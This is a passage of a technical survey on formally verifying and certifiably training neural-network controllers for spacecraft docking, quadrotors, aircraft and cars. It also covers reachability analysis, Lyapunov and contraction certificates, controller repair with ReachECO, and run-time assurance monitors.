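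They also tried to connect the starting states to the goal through a chain of sets, known as a tube. A forward tube begins with the starting states. The verifier finds a set containing every state reachable from them in k steps, then repeats this from the new set until one of the sets fits inside the goal. The team never found a chain that ended inside the goal. A backward tube begins with the goal. The verifier looks for a set from which every state reaches the goal in k steps, then for a set that leads into that one, until the chain covers all the starting states. The team had difficulty finding large enough sets for this. Approximate sets have to err towards being too big in a forward tube, which makes them harder to fit inside the goal, and too small in a backward tube, which makes it harder to cover the starting states.

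Grid reachability takes a bounded part of the state space, here positions within ±10 m and velocities within ±1.6 m/s on each axis, divides it into cells, and draws a graph. An arrow leads from cell A to cell B if at least one state in A can reach B in k steps. If the graph has no cycles and no arrow leaves the grid, every path must end in the goal.

A deputy may stay in one cell for several steps, which already counts as a cycle. If one velocity component keeps the same sign throughout the cell, the deputy is always moving in that direction and must eventually leave, so the verifier can ignore the cycle. The team gave cells in which the sign changes a very narrow velocity range, so that the deputy would leave them within k steps.

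The method failed on longer cycles, which kept appearing as the team refined the grid, and every cell had some path out of the grid. Many of these paths can't be real flights, because the graph joins an arrow from cell A to cell B with an arrow from B to C even when the two depend on different states in B. In an example that Mandal and colleagues print, the deputy crosses a cell 1.56 m wide in a single one-second step. No velocity in that cell exceeds 0.09 m/s on either axis, so a real deputy would need more than ten steps. A few steps after this crossing, the path turns away from the chief and heads for the edge of the grid.

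Finer cells might have removed enough of the false paths, but the team judged that this would take too much effort and worked on certificates instead. The verifier checks a certificate one state at a time, so it never has to link steps into paths.

### A classical controller with a small learned correction

Another way to make a proof easier is to give the network less to do. A classical controller flies the vehicle, and the network only adds a correction, often called a residual. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, from September 2026, applies this to docking. The thrust command is

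u = Ks + π(s)

where K is the matrix of an LQR controller and π is a network trained to imitate a bounded nonlinear correction. The network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons, the size and type that Mandal's team had given up.

The paper can handle this network partly because it proves something different. It compares two flights and shows that, without outside disturbances, they converge to one another from any pair of starting states. It also limits how far a disturbance can push them apart. If two flights start in the same state but experience different disturbance forces dₖ and d′ₖ, then

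√(Σ‖sₖ − s′ₖ‖²) ≤ 1.15 · √(Σ‖dₖ − d′ₖ‖²)

A single one-second push of 0.1 newtons can therefore never shift the deputy by more than 0.115 m, even if each thruster's force is off by up to 5%.

The figure of 1.15 comes from a calculation that includes every neuron and runs out of memory on very deep networks. The paper's own method gives 1.23 and uses matrices whose size depends on the last two layers but not on the network's depth. A much cruder method that treats the whole network as a black box with a maximum sensitivity gives a best bound of 1.79.

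Neither result shows that the deputy docks. All flights may converge to a single path that doesn't lead to the chief, because the constant terms in the network can shift the point where the deputy comes to rest. The analysis also doesn't cover the speed limit.

The docking model also leaves out the thrusters' maximum force. The bound implies that a steady push of 1 newton displaces the deputy by at most 1.15 m, so the controller must push back with at least 0.87 newtons per metre of displacement. At 10 m from its resting point it would command almost 9 newtons, but the thrusters in the original task deliver only 1 newton per axis. Except very close to the chief, the certificate therefore applies to a spacecraft with much stronger thrusters than the benchmark's.

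An engineer can limit the network's output in advance instead of analysing the finished network. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) does this for a robot arm with six joints. The base controller is input-to-state stable, which means that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. The network's correction can then be treated as another disturbance. The paper uses the stability proof to derive a hard limit on the correction, and the network can learn any correction within that limit. No verifier has to examine its weights, and retraining doesn't invalidate the result. The guarantee is conditional on a suitable operating region existing around the reference motion, and computing one for a six-joint arm was intractable.

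A correction can also do harm while staying within safe limits. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026) adds a learned component above a fixed-wing drone's autopilot to adjust the commanded airspeed, altitude and heading. The paper reports that the unmodified autopilot was less aggressive on difficult paths, but held airspeed better and moved the controls less. Whether the correction is worth having depends on which of these the operator cares about.

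### Rewards from a proved envelope

Limiting the network to a small correction keeps it close to one classical controller. An envelope, which specifies all the safe actions in each state, gives the network more freedom because it can choose any of them.

Engineers can prove an envelope safe in differential dynamic logic (dL), a formal logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of the program α. The program can contain differential equations, free choices and a loop that repeats any number of times. If P is "no collision" and α is a loop of deciding and moving, a proof of [α]P rules out collisions for however long the loop runs.

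A car closing in on the car ahead is a simple example. Let p be the gap, v the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between decisions. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows coasting only if the car could coast for the whole of T and still brake in time:

p > vT + v²/(2B)

Before each decision, the gap is larger than the braking distance v²/(2B). Both permitted actions keep it larger until the next decision, so the cars never collide, however long the trip lasts.

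In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch turn such an envelope into part of the reward. They score each inequality by how far it is from failing. They take the lowest score when several conditions must all hold, and the highest when any one is enough. A negative overall score means the action is outside the envelope.

With v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and T = 1 s, coasting requires a gap of more than 20 m. At 18 m, coasting scores −2. The car could still brake in time, so this penalty comes well before any crash, unlike an ordinary collision penalty. The network receives its usual task reward when it stays within the envelope, and the negative score is added when it doesn't. Qian and Mitsch don't reward a large positive margin, because doing so could teach the network to be overcautious.

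The scores mix different units, which can distort the training. At a gap of 12 m, coasting misses its condition by 8 m and the rule for full braking by 5 m/s². Meeting either rule would be enough, so the score is −5, the larger of −8 and −5, even though one is a distance and the other an acceleration. Qian and Mitsch let the engineer rescale the scores for this reason. One of their scaling functions cubes every negative score to penalize violations more heavily. This turns −2 into −8, but it also turns −0.5 into −0.125. Violations smaller than 1 are therefore penalized less, and whether a violation is smaller than 1 depends on the units.

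They demonstrated the method on speed control for a road vehicle. Like any reward, theirs encourages safe behaviour without guaranteeing it, so a verifier still has to check the finished network.

### Checking a network against the envelope

The method that Teuber and colleagues applied to collision avoidance performs that check by verifying that the network picks only actions the envelope allows. The dL proof covers the motion, so the query contains only one copy of the network, even though the conclusion holds for unlimited time.

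Most verifiers don't accept the formulas that define the allowed actions, because they contain products of variables and many combinations of "and" and "or". For collision avoidance, simply rewriting the formulas as standard queries could produce up to 39 trillion queries. Teuber and colleagues group the cases by input region, which reduces the number to about 19,000. They replace the nonlinear parts with linear bounds and then test any counterexample against the exact formula. Without this test, the verifier would have reported false counterexamples for one of the two cases it proved safe.

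The networks that advise climbs and descents have six hidden layers of 45 neurons. For intruders in level flight, they were safe after two of the eight previous advisories and unsafe after the other six. The analysis covered height differences of up to 8,000 ft, vertical speeds of up to 100 ft/s and encounters 6 to 40 seconds ahead. The two proofs took 17 and 21 minutes. In the six unsafe cases, finding the first counterexample took 2 to 83 minutes, and listing every unsafe region took 3.7 to 5.5 hours. Each case had between 5,259 and 49,428 such regions. A less complete search of encounters with climbing or descending intruders found failures even after the two advisories that had been safe for level flight.

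These networks already existed, so the result is weak evidence of what training with an envelope could achieve. The team also trained its own controller to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, and the team discovered only through verification that it was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, sketches a method in which a theorem prover establishes the envelope, the envelope shapes the reward, and a verifier checks the trained network against the same envelope. Any counterexamples lead to retraining or to a narrower claim. The sketch is not backed by experiments and is mainly about safety. Mitsch suggests that a proof of arrival could also contribute a reward, since the quantity that measures progress in the proof could measure progress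 in training. Mandal and colleagues did something similar by hand when they rewarded the docking network for reducing the Manhattan distance.

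## Training on the verifier's own bounds

Certified training puts the verifier's bound for a whole region into the loss, instead of training on single counterexamples. Each update is then meant to lower the worst case that the verifier can't yet rule out.

### Differentiating a bound

Linear bound propagation computes a bound by multiplying and adding weights and taking the larger or smaller of two numbers. A network computes its output with the same kinds of operation, so ordinary training software can also calculate how the bound changes with each weight. Li and colleagues consider this a practical advantage over solvers such as dReal, which return a verdict or a state but no gradient. One pass of bound propagation takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation, so a training loop can run one at every update.

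The two-neuron altitude controller, which had a fixed gain of 0.5, shows what this kind of training favours. Suppose training can now choose the gain k:

c = −k·ReLU(e) + k·ReLU(−e)

The altitude error e lies between −1 and 1, and the next error is e + c = (1 − k)e. The best gain is k = 1, which removes any error in one step.

The verifier replaces each ReLU with a line above and a line below. If the lower line has slope α, the next error is at most

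(1 − k(α + 0.5))e + 0.5k

The largest value of this expression for e between −1 and 1 is |1 − k(α + 0.5)| + 0.5k, and the verifier picks the α between 0 and 1 that makes it smallest. For gains up to 2/3, the best slope is 1 and the bound is 1 − k, which is exact. For gains from 2/3 to 2, the best slope is 1/k − 0.5, which makes the first term zero and leaves a bound of k/2.

| Gain k | True range of the next error | Best linear bound |
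|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |
| 2/3 | ±0.33 | ±0.33 |
| 0.8 | ±0.2 | ±0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | ±0.5 |

If the loss is the bound itself, gradient descent raises k when it is below 2/3 and lowers it when it is above. Training therefore settles at k = 2/3, where the bound is 1/3, even if it starts from the perfect gain of 1. Training on individual states to minimise the same error would settle at 1, because the command at k = 1 cancels the error exactly. The straight lines capture only part of that cancellation, so the bound is lowest at a smaller gain.

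So the method favours controllers that are easy to verify, and these may perform worse than the best available one. How much worse depends on the requirement and on the form of the loss. If the next error only has to stay within ±0.6, the verifier can prove that every gain k from 0.4 to 1.2 meets the requirement. Training with a loss that falls to zero once the proof succeeds does not move k within that range.

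### Reachable boxes over a whole flight

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, apply the idea to complete flights. They use no reward from a simulator. The controller starts with random weights and learns only from computed boxes:

1. Take the box of all allowed starting states.
2. Use CROWN, the bound propagation method behind alpha-beta-CROWN, to compute a box that contains every possible next state. Repeat this from each new box until the end of the horizon.
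3. Compute a loss from the whole sequence of boxes.
4. Adjust the weights by one gradient step, which takes all the time steps into account.
5. Check whether the boxes now satisfy the requirement. If they don't, return to step 1.

The loss is a weighted sum of several terms:

- Goal distance: how far the centre of each box is from the centre of the goal.
- Overlap: the volume that each box shares with the goal, which training should increase, or with an obstacle, which it should decrease.
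- Box volume: the product of the box's widths.
- Invariance: how far the sides of the box move from one step to the next, counted only late in the flight.

The overlap terms can't guide training on their own. A box that doesn't touch the goal has zero overlap with it, and a small change in the weights usually leaves that at zero, so there is no gradient. The distance term has to bring the boxes to the goal first. (For the first experiment, the paper prints a weight of +20 for goal overlap and −15 for obstacle overlap. In a loss that training minimises, these signs are the wrong way round, so they are probably a misprint.)

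The first experiment uses a unicycle, a simple model of a vehicle that moves forward and turns. It starts within 0.1 of the point (0, 1) and has to reach a goal around (7, 7) while avoiding two obstacles. Chaudhury and colleagues first trained an affine controller with only eight parameters. Its sampled paths avoided the obstacles, but its boxes overlapped one of them, so this didn't prove avoidance. They then trained a network with three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons. None of its boxes touched an obstacle in 24 steps, which proves avoidance at those steps for every allowed start. The paper also reports that the vehicle reaches the goal, but doesn't say that a whole box fits inside the goal region, which a proof of arrival would require.

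In the second experiment, Chaudhury and colleagues tested the volume term by training two controllers, one with a weight of 4 on box volume and the other with a weight of 0.05. The sampled paths were almost identical, but the first controller had much tighter boxes. Unlike in the altitude example, the controller became easier to verify without flying visibly worse. Chaudhury and colleagues hope that such controllers will allow a fast verifier to run during operation, when the requirements may change.

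The invariance term can turn a calculation over a few steps into a claim about all future time. In a third unicycle experiment, the box at step 23 fitted inside the box at step 22, so every state in the earlier box leads back into it and the vehicle can never leave. But the guarantee is loose, because the invariant set was about 5.5 long and 1.0 wide, while the goal was a square with sides of length 1. A vehicle could remain 3.6 short of the goal's centre forever without contradicting the proof.

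The largest test used a quadrotor model with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The network directly commands the acceleration along each axis, so the model leaves out the tilting that a real quadrotor needs to move sideways. The vehicle starts anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1 and has 20 steps of 0.4 seconds to fly past two spherical obstacles. An extra loss term applies when a box is within a distance of 1 of an obstacle, which gives training a gradient before they touch.

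After 3,000 training rounds, no box touched an obstacle, which proves that the controller avoids the obstacles at each of the 20 steps. The evidence that it moves towards the goal comes from sampled flights. Chaudhury and colleagues didn't train it to stay at the goal.

They compared their method with one that Wang, Huang and colleagues published in 2021, which also trains on reachable sets but estimates the gradient numerically. The basic way to do this is to change one weight slightly, rerun the verifier and measure the change in the result. The unicycle network has 1,170 weights and biases, so this would take 1,170 extra runs per update. Differentiating the bounds gives the whole gradient in a single backward pass. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables, training took 44.5 seconds with differentiated bounds and 187.6 seconds with numerical gradients.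 The numerical method also did poorly on the unicycle, where its controller was sensitive to the starting state.

Because the loss adds up competing terms, a lower total doesn't always mean a safer controller. A controller could clip an obstacle and still get a lower total by approaching the goal faster. The quadrotor's loss ended at 2,382, but only the final boxes show whether the proof succeeded.

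### Splitting the region during training

Splitting reduces the bias in the altitude example. Suppose the verifier cuts the range from −1 to 1 into three equal parts and training minimises the worst of the three bounds. The bounds on the outer parts are exact because each neuron is always on or always off there. The bound on the middle part is still loose, but that part is only a third as wide as the full range. Training now settles at k = 6/7, with a next error of at most 1/7. A single cut at zero makes the bounds on both halves exact, and training then reaches the perfect gain of 1.

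Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, make splitting part of the training. Their method, CT-BaB, trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function V. The certified region of attraction consists of the states in a chosen box where V(s) is below a threshold ρ. From every such state, V must shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ in one step, and the vehicle must stay in the box. Shi and colleagues express this as a single number for each state:

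min{ρ − V(s), max(0, V(g(s)) − (1 − κ)V(s)) + distance of g(s) outside the box}

As before, g(s) is the state after s. The condition holds at s if this number is zero or less. Outside the certified region, the first entry is zero or less, so nothing more is required there.

A bound on the violation over the whole box would be far too loose, so the training data is a set of smaller boxes that cover it. For each smaller box, linear bound propagation gives an upper limit on the violation, and the loss is the average of the limits that are still positive, with a small safety margin. A second loss term uses projected gradient descent to search each box for an actual violation. This removes most real counterexamples early, and training on the bounds then only has to make the unproven boxes provable.

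After each pass through the data, the program cuts every unproved box in half. It tries a cut along each state variable and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. This concentrates the small boxes where the bounds are loosest. A proved box stays whole unless later training breaks its proof.

As in the docking work, training could reduce the loss by shrinking the certified region. CT-BaB therefore samples random states and adds a penalty whenever too few of them lie inside that region.

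Shi and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover. Its six state variables are two positions, a tilt angle and their rates of change. Training took an hour and a half and split 46,336 boxes into 29 million, 95.6% of which were proved by the end. Alpha-beta-CROWN then split the rest further until the proof was complete. This last step is necessary because the loss is an average and can be small while some boxes remain unproved.

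The table compares this with the best earlier method, which trains on counterexamples:

| Vehicle | State variables | Proof time, counterexample training | Proof time, CT-BaB | CT-BaB, reusing training boxes | Size of CT-BaB's region relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar take-off and landing aircraft | 6 | No model available | 109 s | 16 s | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 16 times |
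| Planar quadrotor with incomplete measurements | 8 | 8.9 h | Over 12 h | 0.8 h | 164 times |

Li and colleagues say that the certified model of the planar quadrotor is five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The times in their table imply a much larger speedup, about 27 times from scratch and 80 times with the training boxes. The figure of five probably comes from an earlier version of the paper.

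In the hardest case, with incomplete measurements, alpha-beta-CROWN could verify the trained network only when it started from the boxes made during training, and it still had to check 2.7 billion parts. This proof also covered a much larger region than the earlier one, so the two proof times are for different claims.

Volume ratios can mislead in six or eight dimensions. In six dimensions, a region with 16 times the volume of another of the same shape extends only about 1.6 times as far in each direction. The planar quadrotor's certified region fills about 1% of the box that training covered, which is less restrictive than it sounds because even an ellipsoid that touched every side of the box would fill only 8%.

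All of these proofs assume exact equations of motion and no disturbances. Shi and colleagues name the number of state variables as the main limitation, because splitting the state space becomes impractical in higher dimensions. They suggest splitting on the network's neurons instead, which verifiers can already do.

### Larger regions with weaker evidence

Training on sampled states can find much larger regions of attraction than training on bounds, but those regions are harder to verify. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows this for vehicles modeled in continuous time.

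Their method uses a theorem by Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction. An ordinary Lyapunov function gives only some part of it. Let φ(t, s) be the state at time t of a flight that starts at s, with the target at the origin. For positive constants a and p, one suitable function is

W(s) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖φ(t, s)‖ᵖ dt)

The integral adds up the vehicle's distance from the target over the whole flight. If the vehicle settles quickly, the integral is small and W is close to 0. If it never settles, the integral is infinite and W is 1, so the region of attraction is the set of states where W is below 1. A network can learn W from short stretches of simulated flight, because the value at the start of a stretch follows from the value at its end and the part of the integral in between. In practice, stretches of 0.01 seconds were enough to help.

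The first stage trains the controller and W together. It draws half of its states from inside the current estimate of the region and half from beyond its edge, because random sampling would rarely hit the region. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, the region filled less than 1% of the training box. The training box also grows during this stage to include the furthest states that successful flights pass through. The second stage is ordinary training on counterexamples, which the program finds by gradient search.

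Both stages were necessary. After the first stage alone, all sampled flights of the cart and of a planar quadrotor settled at the target, but the certificates failed every stricter check. With counterexample training alone, even the sampled flights failed.

The evidence gets weaker as the number of state variables rises:

- Two and four variables: alpha-beta-CROWN proved the Lyapunov condition everywhere in the region except a small set around the target. The proof for the cart took 21 hours.
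- Six variables: for two aircraft and a planar quadrotor, a strong gradient search found no counterexamples. The only formal proof was for the quadrotor. It took 58 hours and showed that the vehicle never leaves a smaller set around the target, which doesn't establish that it settles there.
- Twelve variables: for a full quadrotor, longer searches often still found counterexamples. The main evidence is that all of more than a million sampled flights settled.

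The planar quadrotor's region had about 150,000 times the volume of CT-BaB's, or roughly seven times the extent in each direction, but only CT-BaB's region came with a proof. The conditions also differ, because CT-BaB works with discrete time steps. In continuous time the verifier has to bound the product of the Lyapunov function's gradient and the vehicle's motion, and bounds on products are often loose.

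The same experiments raise doubts about CT-BaB's reliability. The team ran an earlier version of it five times on each system with different random seeds. It succeeded in four of the five runs on the planar quadrotor but only one of five on the cart. The two papers share authors, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the failures.

*Neural-NPV Control* relies entirely on sampled evidence. Its quadrotor controller responds to measured disturbance forces, and all of the million flights sampled from its estimated region settled at the target. In a separate test, a gradient search found violations of the Lyapunov condition in about 1% of its million samples. In the paper, rates around this level count as a pass. In a proof, one confirmed violation inside the claimed region would be enough to reject the certificate, even if the controller works.

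### A ten-state quadrotor in eleven minutes

Training on bounds has gone beyond six or eight state variables when the property being verified suits the method. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables in 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The property is contraction, which means nearby flights move closer together. A contracting controller can follow any path the vehicle can fly, because the planned path is itself a possible flight and nearby flights move closer to it.

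One network learns the controller and another learns how to measure the distance between flights. The measure can vary with the state and weigh some combinations of errors more heavily than others. A ten-by-ten matrix describes how small differences between flights grow or shrink under this measure. Contraction requires that the matrix show no growth in any direction, for any state in the region.

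CROWN computes a range for each of the matrix's 100 entries. Testing every combination of extreme values would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, or about 10³⁰. A theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which a graphics card can check in parallel. The loss is zero only when every check succeeds, so reaching zero completes the proof for the current region. Training began with a region 1% of the final size along each axis and enlarged it every time the loss reached zero.

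The way a formula is written also affects how tight its bounds are. In a simplified version of an example in the paper, x is between 0.5 and 1, y is between −2 and −1.5, and z is between −0.5 and 1.5. The expressions x(y + xz) and xy + x²z are equal, but interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so only the first can be used to prove that the quantity is never positive. Harapanahalli and colleagues similarly rearranged the contraction condition so that related terms could offset each other before the bounds became loose.

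The proved region is large, covering positions within ±10 and velocities within ±5 on each axis, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees, and yaw up to 90 degrees. But the proof doesn't show that flights stay inside this region, and contraction isn't guaranteed for those that leave it. A guarantee about following a path requires a tube of states around that path to lie entirely within the region.

The paper gives a simple way to find such a tube, but the resulting tube is very narrow. The learned measure can stretch distances by a factor of up to √50, or about 7, so the start must be at least seven times closer to the path than the path is to the edge of the region. Roll and pitch have the tightest limits, at 0.39 radians, so even for a quadrotor hovering at the centre, this guarantee covers only starts within about 0.056 of the planned state. That corresponds to 3 degrees of tilt with no other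 error, or 6 cm of position error if positions are in metres. The exact tube may be wider, but finding it requires searching for shortest paths under the learned measure.

The evidence for larger errors comes from simulation. In one test, Harapanahalli and colleagues started 100 flights at random points in the region and had them follow a knot-shaped path. Some left the proved region, but the controller brought them back and onto the path. The proof also doesn't limit how fast the controller can change the thrust and angles. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave bounded commands and a region that flights can't leave to future work.

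### Building easy bounds into the network

An engineer can also tighten bounds by restricting the network before training. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. This property lets them derive limits on the Lyapunov network's second and third derivatives. A verifier can then approximate the function by curves as well as straight lines, so it needs fewer splits.

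Training uses sampled states, and a branch-and-bound program produces the proof afterwards. The limit on the networks' steepness doesn't rule out any stable system in principle, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a small constant makes it less steep without changing where it decreases. Scaling down the controller, however, weakens its commands and changes the flight. Wei and colleagues accept that the networks can represent fewer functions in exchange for faster verification, and suggest relaxing the limit for the controller by allowing it a larger multiple.

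Their condition also includes disturbances. The loss is calculated with the worst disturbance allowed at each state, and the Lyapunov function must still fall. A persistent disturbance keeps the vehicle from settling exactly at the target, so a successful proof shows that the vehicle eventually stays within some distance of the target. They tested the method on six systems, including a planar quadrotor.

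### Sets in reinforcement learning, and a gliding drone

The methods so far need equations of motion for training. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) brings sets into ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded experience. An actor network picks the action, and a critic network estimates the total future reward. The method replaces each recorded state with a zonotope, a set that can have slanted sides, and computes a set that contains all the actor's possible actions. It then passes the states and actions through the critic to get a set of reward estimates.

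The loss still pulls the centre of that set towards the observed target, as in ordinary training, but the gradients cover the entire set and flow back through the critic to the actor. The set of actions is a guaranteed bound on how the actor responds to a range of inputs at one moment, but the reward estimates don't guarantee anything about the flight because the critic learned them from sampled experience. A claim about the closed loop still needs a separate reachability analysis of the finished controller.

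*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) shows how far these techniques are from routine use. It studies drones a few centimetres across that glide like the winged seeds of *Alsomitra macrocarpa*, a tropical climbing plant. The wind would carry the drones, perhaps to monitor weather or pollution, and the controller has to keep each one close to a target path. The team developed a robust training method for networks that output continuous commands, and checked the results with Vehicle and CORA.

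The training improved performance and robustness, but Kessler and colleagues call the methods "limited in scope and usefulness". Both tools had systematic limitations, and the complexity of the drone's motion limited the reachability analysis. The system also differed substantially from the benchmarks in the annual verification competitions, so tools that do well in those competitions may not do well on a new vehicle.

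## Repair and run-time protection when the proof fails

Training can produce a controller that flies well in simulation but cannot be proved safe, either because it is unsafe in some states or because the verifier's bounds are too loose. Retraining it could make safe states unsafe, so an engineer can instead change its commands only where the proof fails, or leave it unchanged and add a trusted system that overrides it in flight.

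### Changing commands only where the proof fails

Kresse and colleagues published a repair program called ReachECO in November 2026. The name refers to engineering change orders, the small patches that chip designers make to a finished circuit instead of redesigning it.

ReachECO needs a controller that divides the state space into small boxes, called policy cells, and gives the same command everywhere in a cell. Kresse and colleagues built theirs from lookup tables instead of ordinary neurons. Each table takes six bits and returns one. Gradient descent can train the tables, and the trained controller runs as a Boolean circuit. Thresholds convert the measurements into bits for the circuit. The docking controller has 161 thresholds for each of its four state variables, which produce about 690 million cells. The verifier can get the exact command for any cell from the circuit, so it only has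 to bound the vehicle's motion.

The repair has six steps:

1. Compute the reachable set forward in time as a collection of boxes, each inside one cell. Include the states the vehicle passes through between commands.
2. Stop when the current command could take a box into an unsafe state.
3. Look for a different command for this failing box. The command must be safe, and every box it leads to must also have a safe command, for as many steps as the search looks ahead.
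4. If no command works, go back to the box one step earlier and look one step further ahead.
5. Once every failing box has a safe continuation, choose one command for each cell so that all the continuations work together.
6. Resume the forward computation from the earliest step that the change affects. Finish at the end of the horizon, or sooner if the new boxes all lie inside the previous ones, which proves safety for all time.

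Suppose a car is 12 m from an obstacle and moving towards it at 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, but the controller chooses to coast. The car is safe for the first second, but it ends up 2 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, too late to stop even with full braking. ReachECO therefore goes back to the 12 m point and checks two steps ahead. Braking for one second leaves the car 4.5 m away at 5 m/s, and braking for another second stops it 2 m short of the obstacle. A simpler repair that blocked only commands with an unsafe next step would have let the car coast at 12 m, because the next second is safe.

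Two failing boxes in the same cell may need different commands. ReachECO uses a constraint solver to search for commands that satisfy every requirement and stay close to the original ones. If no such commands exist, the program goes further back in time for some of the conflicting boxes. It also records states from which every command it tried leads to failure. In a cruise-control test, keeping this record cut the average time for repair and verification from 163 seconds to 29.

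The finished repair is a small circuit beside the original one. It uses the threshold bits to detect the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. In all other cells the correction is zero, so the command is unchanged.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the stated horizon. They also prove that the program always stops, either with a controller or with the answer "unknown", provided the solver finds a joint choice whenever one exists. It stops because there are finitely many cells and commands, and each repair rules out the controller that has just failed. Under the same assumption, ReachECO will find a safe controller if the search tries every command and some choice of commands would pass the box-based check. In practice it tries only a few commands, so an "unknown" may mean that the search left out the right one. It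 may also mean that the boxes were too loose.

### Three repaired docking controllers

For the docking task, Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers with PPO and verified them for starting positions with x and y between 70 and 120 m and starting speeds of up to 0.28 m/s along each axis. This region contains the starting region of the competition task on which CLIPPER and five other tools got no result. The computed sets reached the 0.7 m docking square after more than 850 one-second steps, so the proof covers docking as well as the speed limit.

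| Controller | Safe test flights before repair | Cells changed | Lookup tables added | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 50 | 15 min |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 23 min |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | About 6,400 | 65 min |

The third controller broke the speed limit in almost a quarter of its test flights, yet its repair changed fewer than one cell in 100,000. The repairs did not reduce the reward of any of the three controllers. The largest patch is about three times the size of the controller's learned layers, which contain 2,048 tables. But blocking every step that could cross the speed limit without using the reachable set would take at least 87,000 extra tables.

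The success on docking depends heavily on the type of controller. The competition's own network, which has 512 tanh neurons, is still unproved, and ReachECO can't repair it. The proof also covers only one corner of the space around the chief. The second controller needed no repair in the proved region, but it broke the limit in 4.4% of flights when started from random points on a full circle of radius 130 m.

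In the cruise-control test, the five original controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of sampled runs. Given the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, ReachECO repaired and verified each controller in about 2 seconds and changed the command in 8% of states. Retraining on the verifier's counterexamples also led to a proof, in 25 seconds, but it changed the command in 97% of states, and the average change was nine times as large. When only collisions themselves were specified as unsafe, ReachECO took 19 seconds. Further reinforcement learning from the same information never produced a controller that passed every sampled test.

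The simulated car that had failed verification after 1,000 clean runs needed changes to 39 cells, and the repair took 42 seconds. The sampled runs almost never visited some of these cells, so changing those cells may not have prevented any real crash.

All three test problems have at most four state variables. Long searches take a lot of computation, and each vehicle needs its own bounds on the motion between commands. Ordinary ReLU networks can also be patched. In the cruise-control test, an existing method called REASSURE changed only 1.2% of states, but the verifier didn't support the patched network, so there was no proof.

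### A monitor, a switching rule and a backup

Run-time assurance leaves the network unchanged and checks its commands during flight. A monitor predicts where each command would take the vehicle. If the vehicle would leave a set of states from which it can always stay safe, a switching rule replaces the command with one from a trusted backup controller.

In an earlier docking study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared several run-time assurance designs. An explicit monitor uses a formula for the safe set. An implicit monitor needs no formula but takes more computation, because it simulates the backup controller from the predicted state and checks that the vehicle stays safe. The designs also differ in how they intervene. A simplex design switches completely to the backup, while a filter makes the smallest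 change that keeps the vehicle safe.

Suppose the deputy is 50 m from the chief and approaching at 0.25 m/s, and the network commands full thrust towards the chief. One second later the deputy would be moving at 0.33 m/s, above the 0.30 m/s limit. A simplex design would reject the command and might brake instead. A filter would reduce the thrust from 1 newton to about 0.62 newtons, letting the deputy speed up to just below the limit.

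Because the monitor checks every command, the safety argument doesn't depend on the network. But the argument covers only safety, and an aircraft may never reach its destination if its network keeps triggering the backup.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16 fighter uses the same idea to protect a human pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software pulls it up. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system, according to Defence Blog. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took over.

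The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. This is strong evidence that an automatic override can work in service, but weaker evidence that one would work with a neural controller, which might trigger it far more often than a trained pilot does.

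### Training with the protection switched on

An engineer can also run the monitor during training, so that the network trains in the same system it will fly in. The network may then learn to rely on the monitor. To test this, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 networks on a pendulum and on docking in two and three dimensions, then ran them with the monitor on and off. In the docking runs, the deputy started at rest 100 to 150 m from the chief, and a run counted as successful if the deputy came within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s.

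Each row of the table averages ten networks trained with PPO on two-dimensional docking:

| Protection during training | Penalty | Docked with protection on | Docked with protection off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, implicit | None | 92% | 34% |
| Simplex, implicit | For each intervention | 73% | 46% |
| Simplex, explicit | None | 85% | 83% |
| Simplex, explicit | For each intervention | 88% | 89% |
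| None | For speeding | 67% | 68% |

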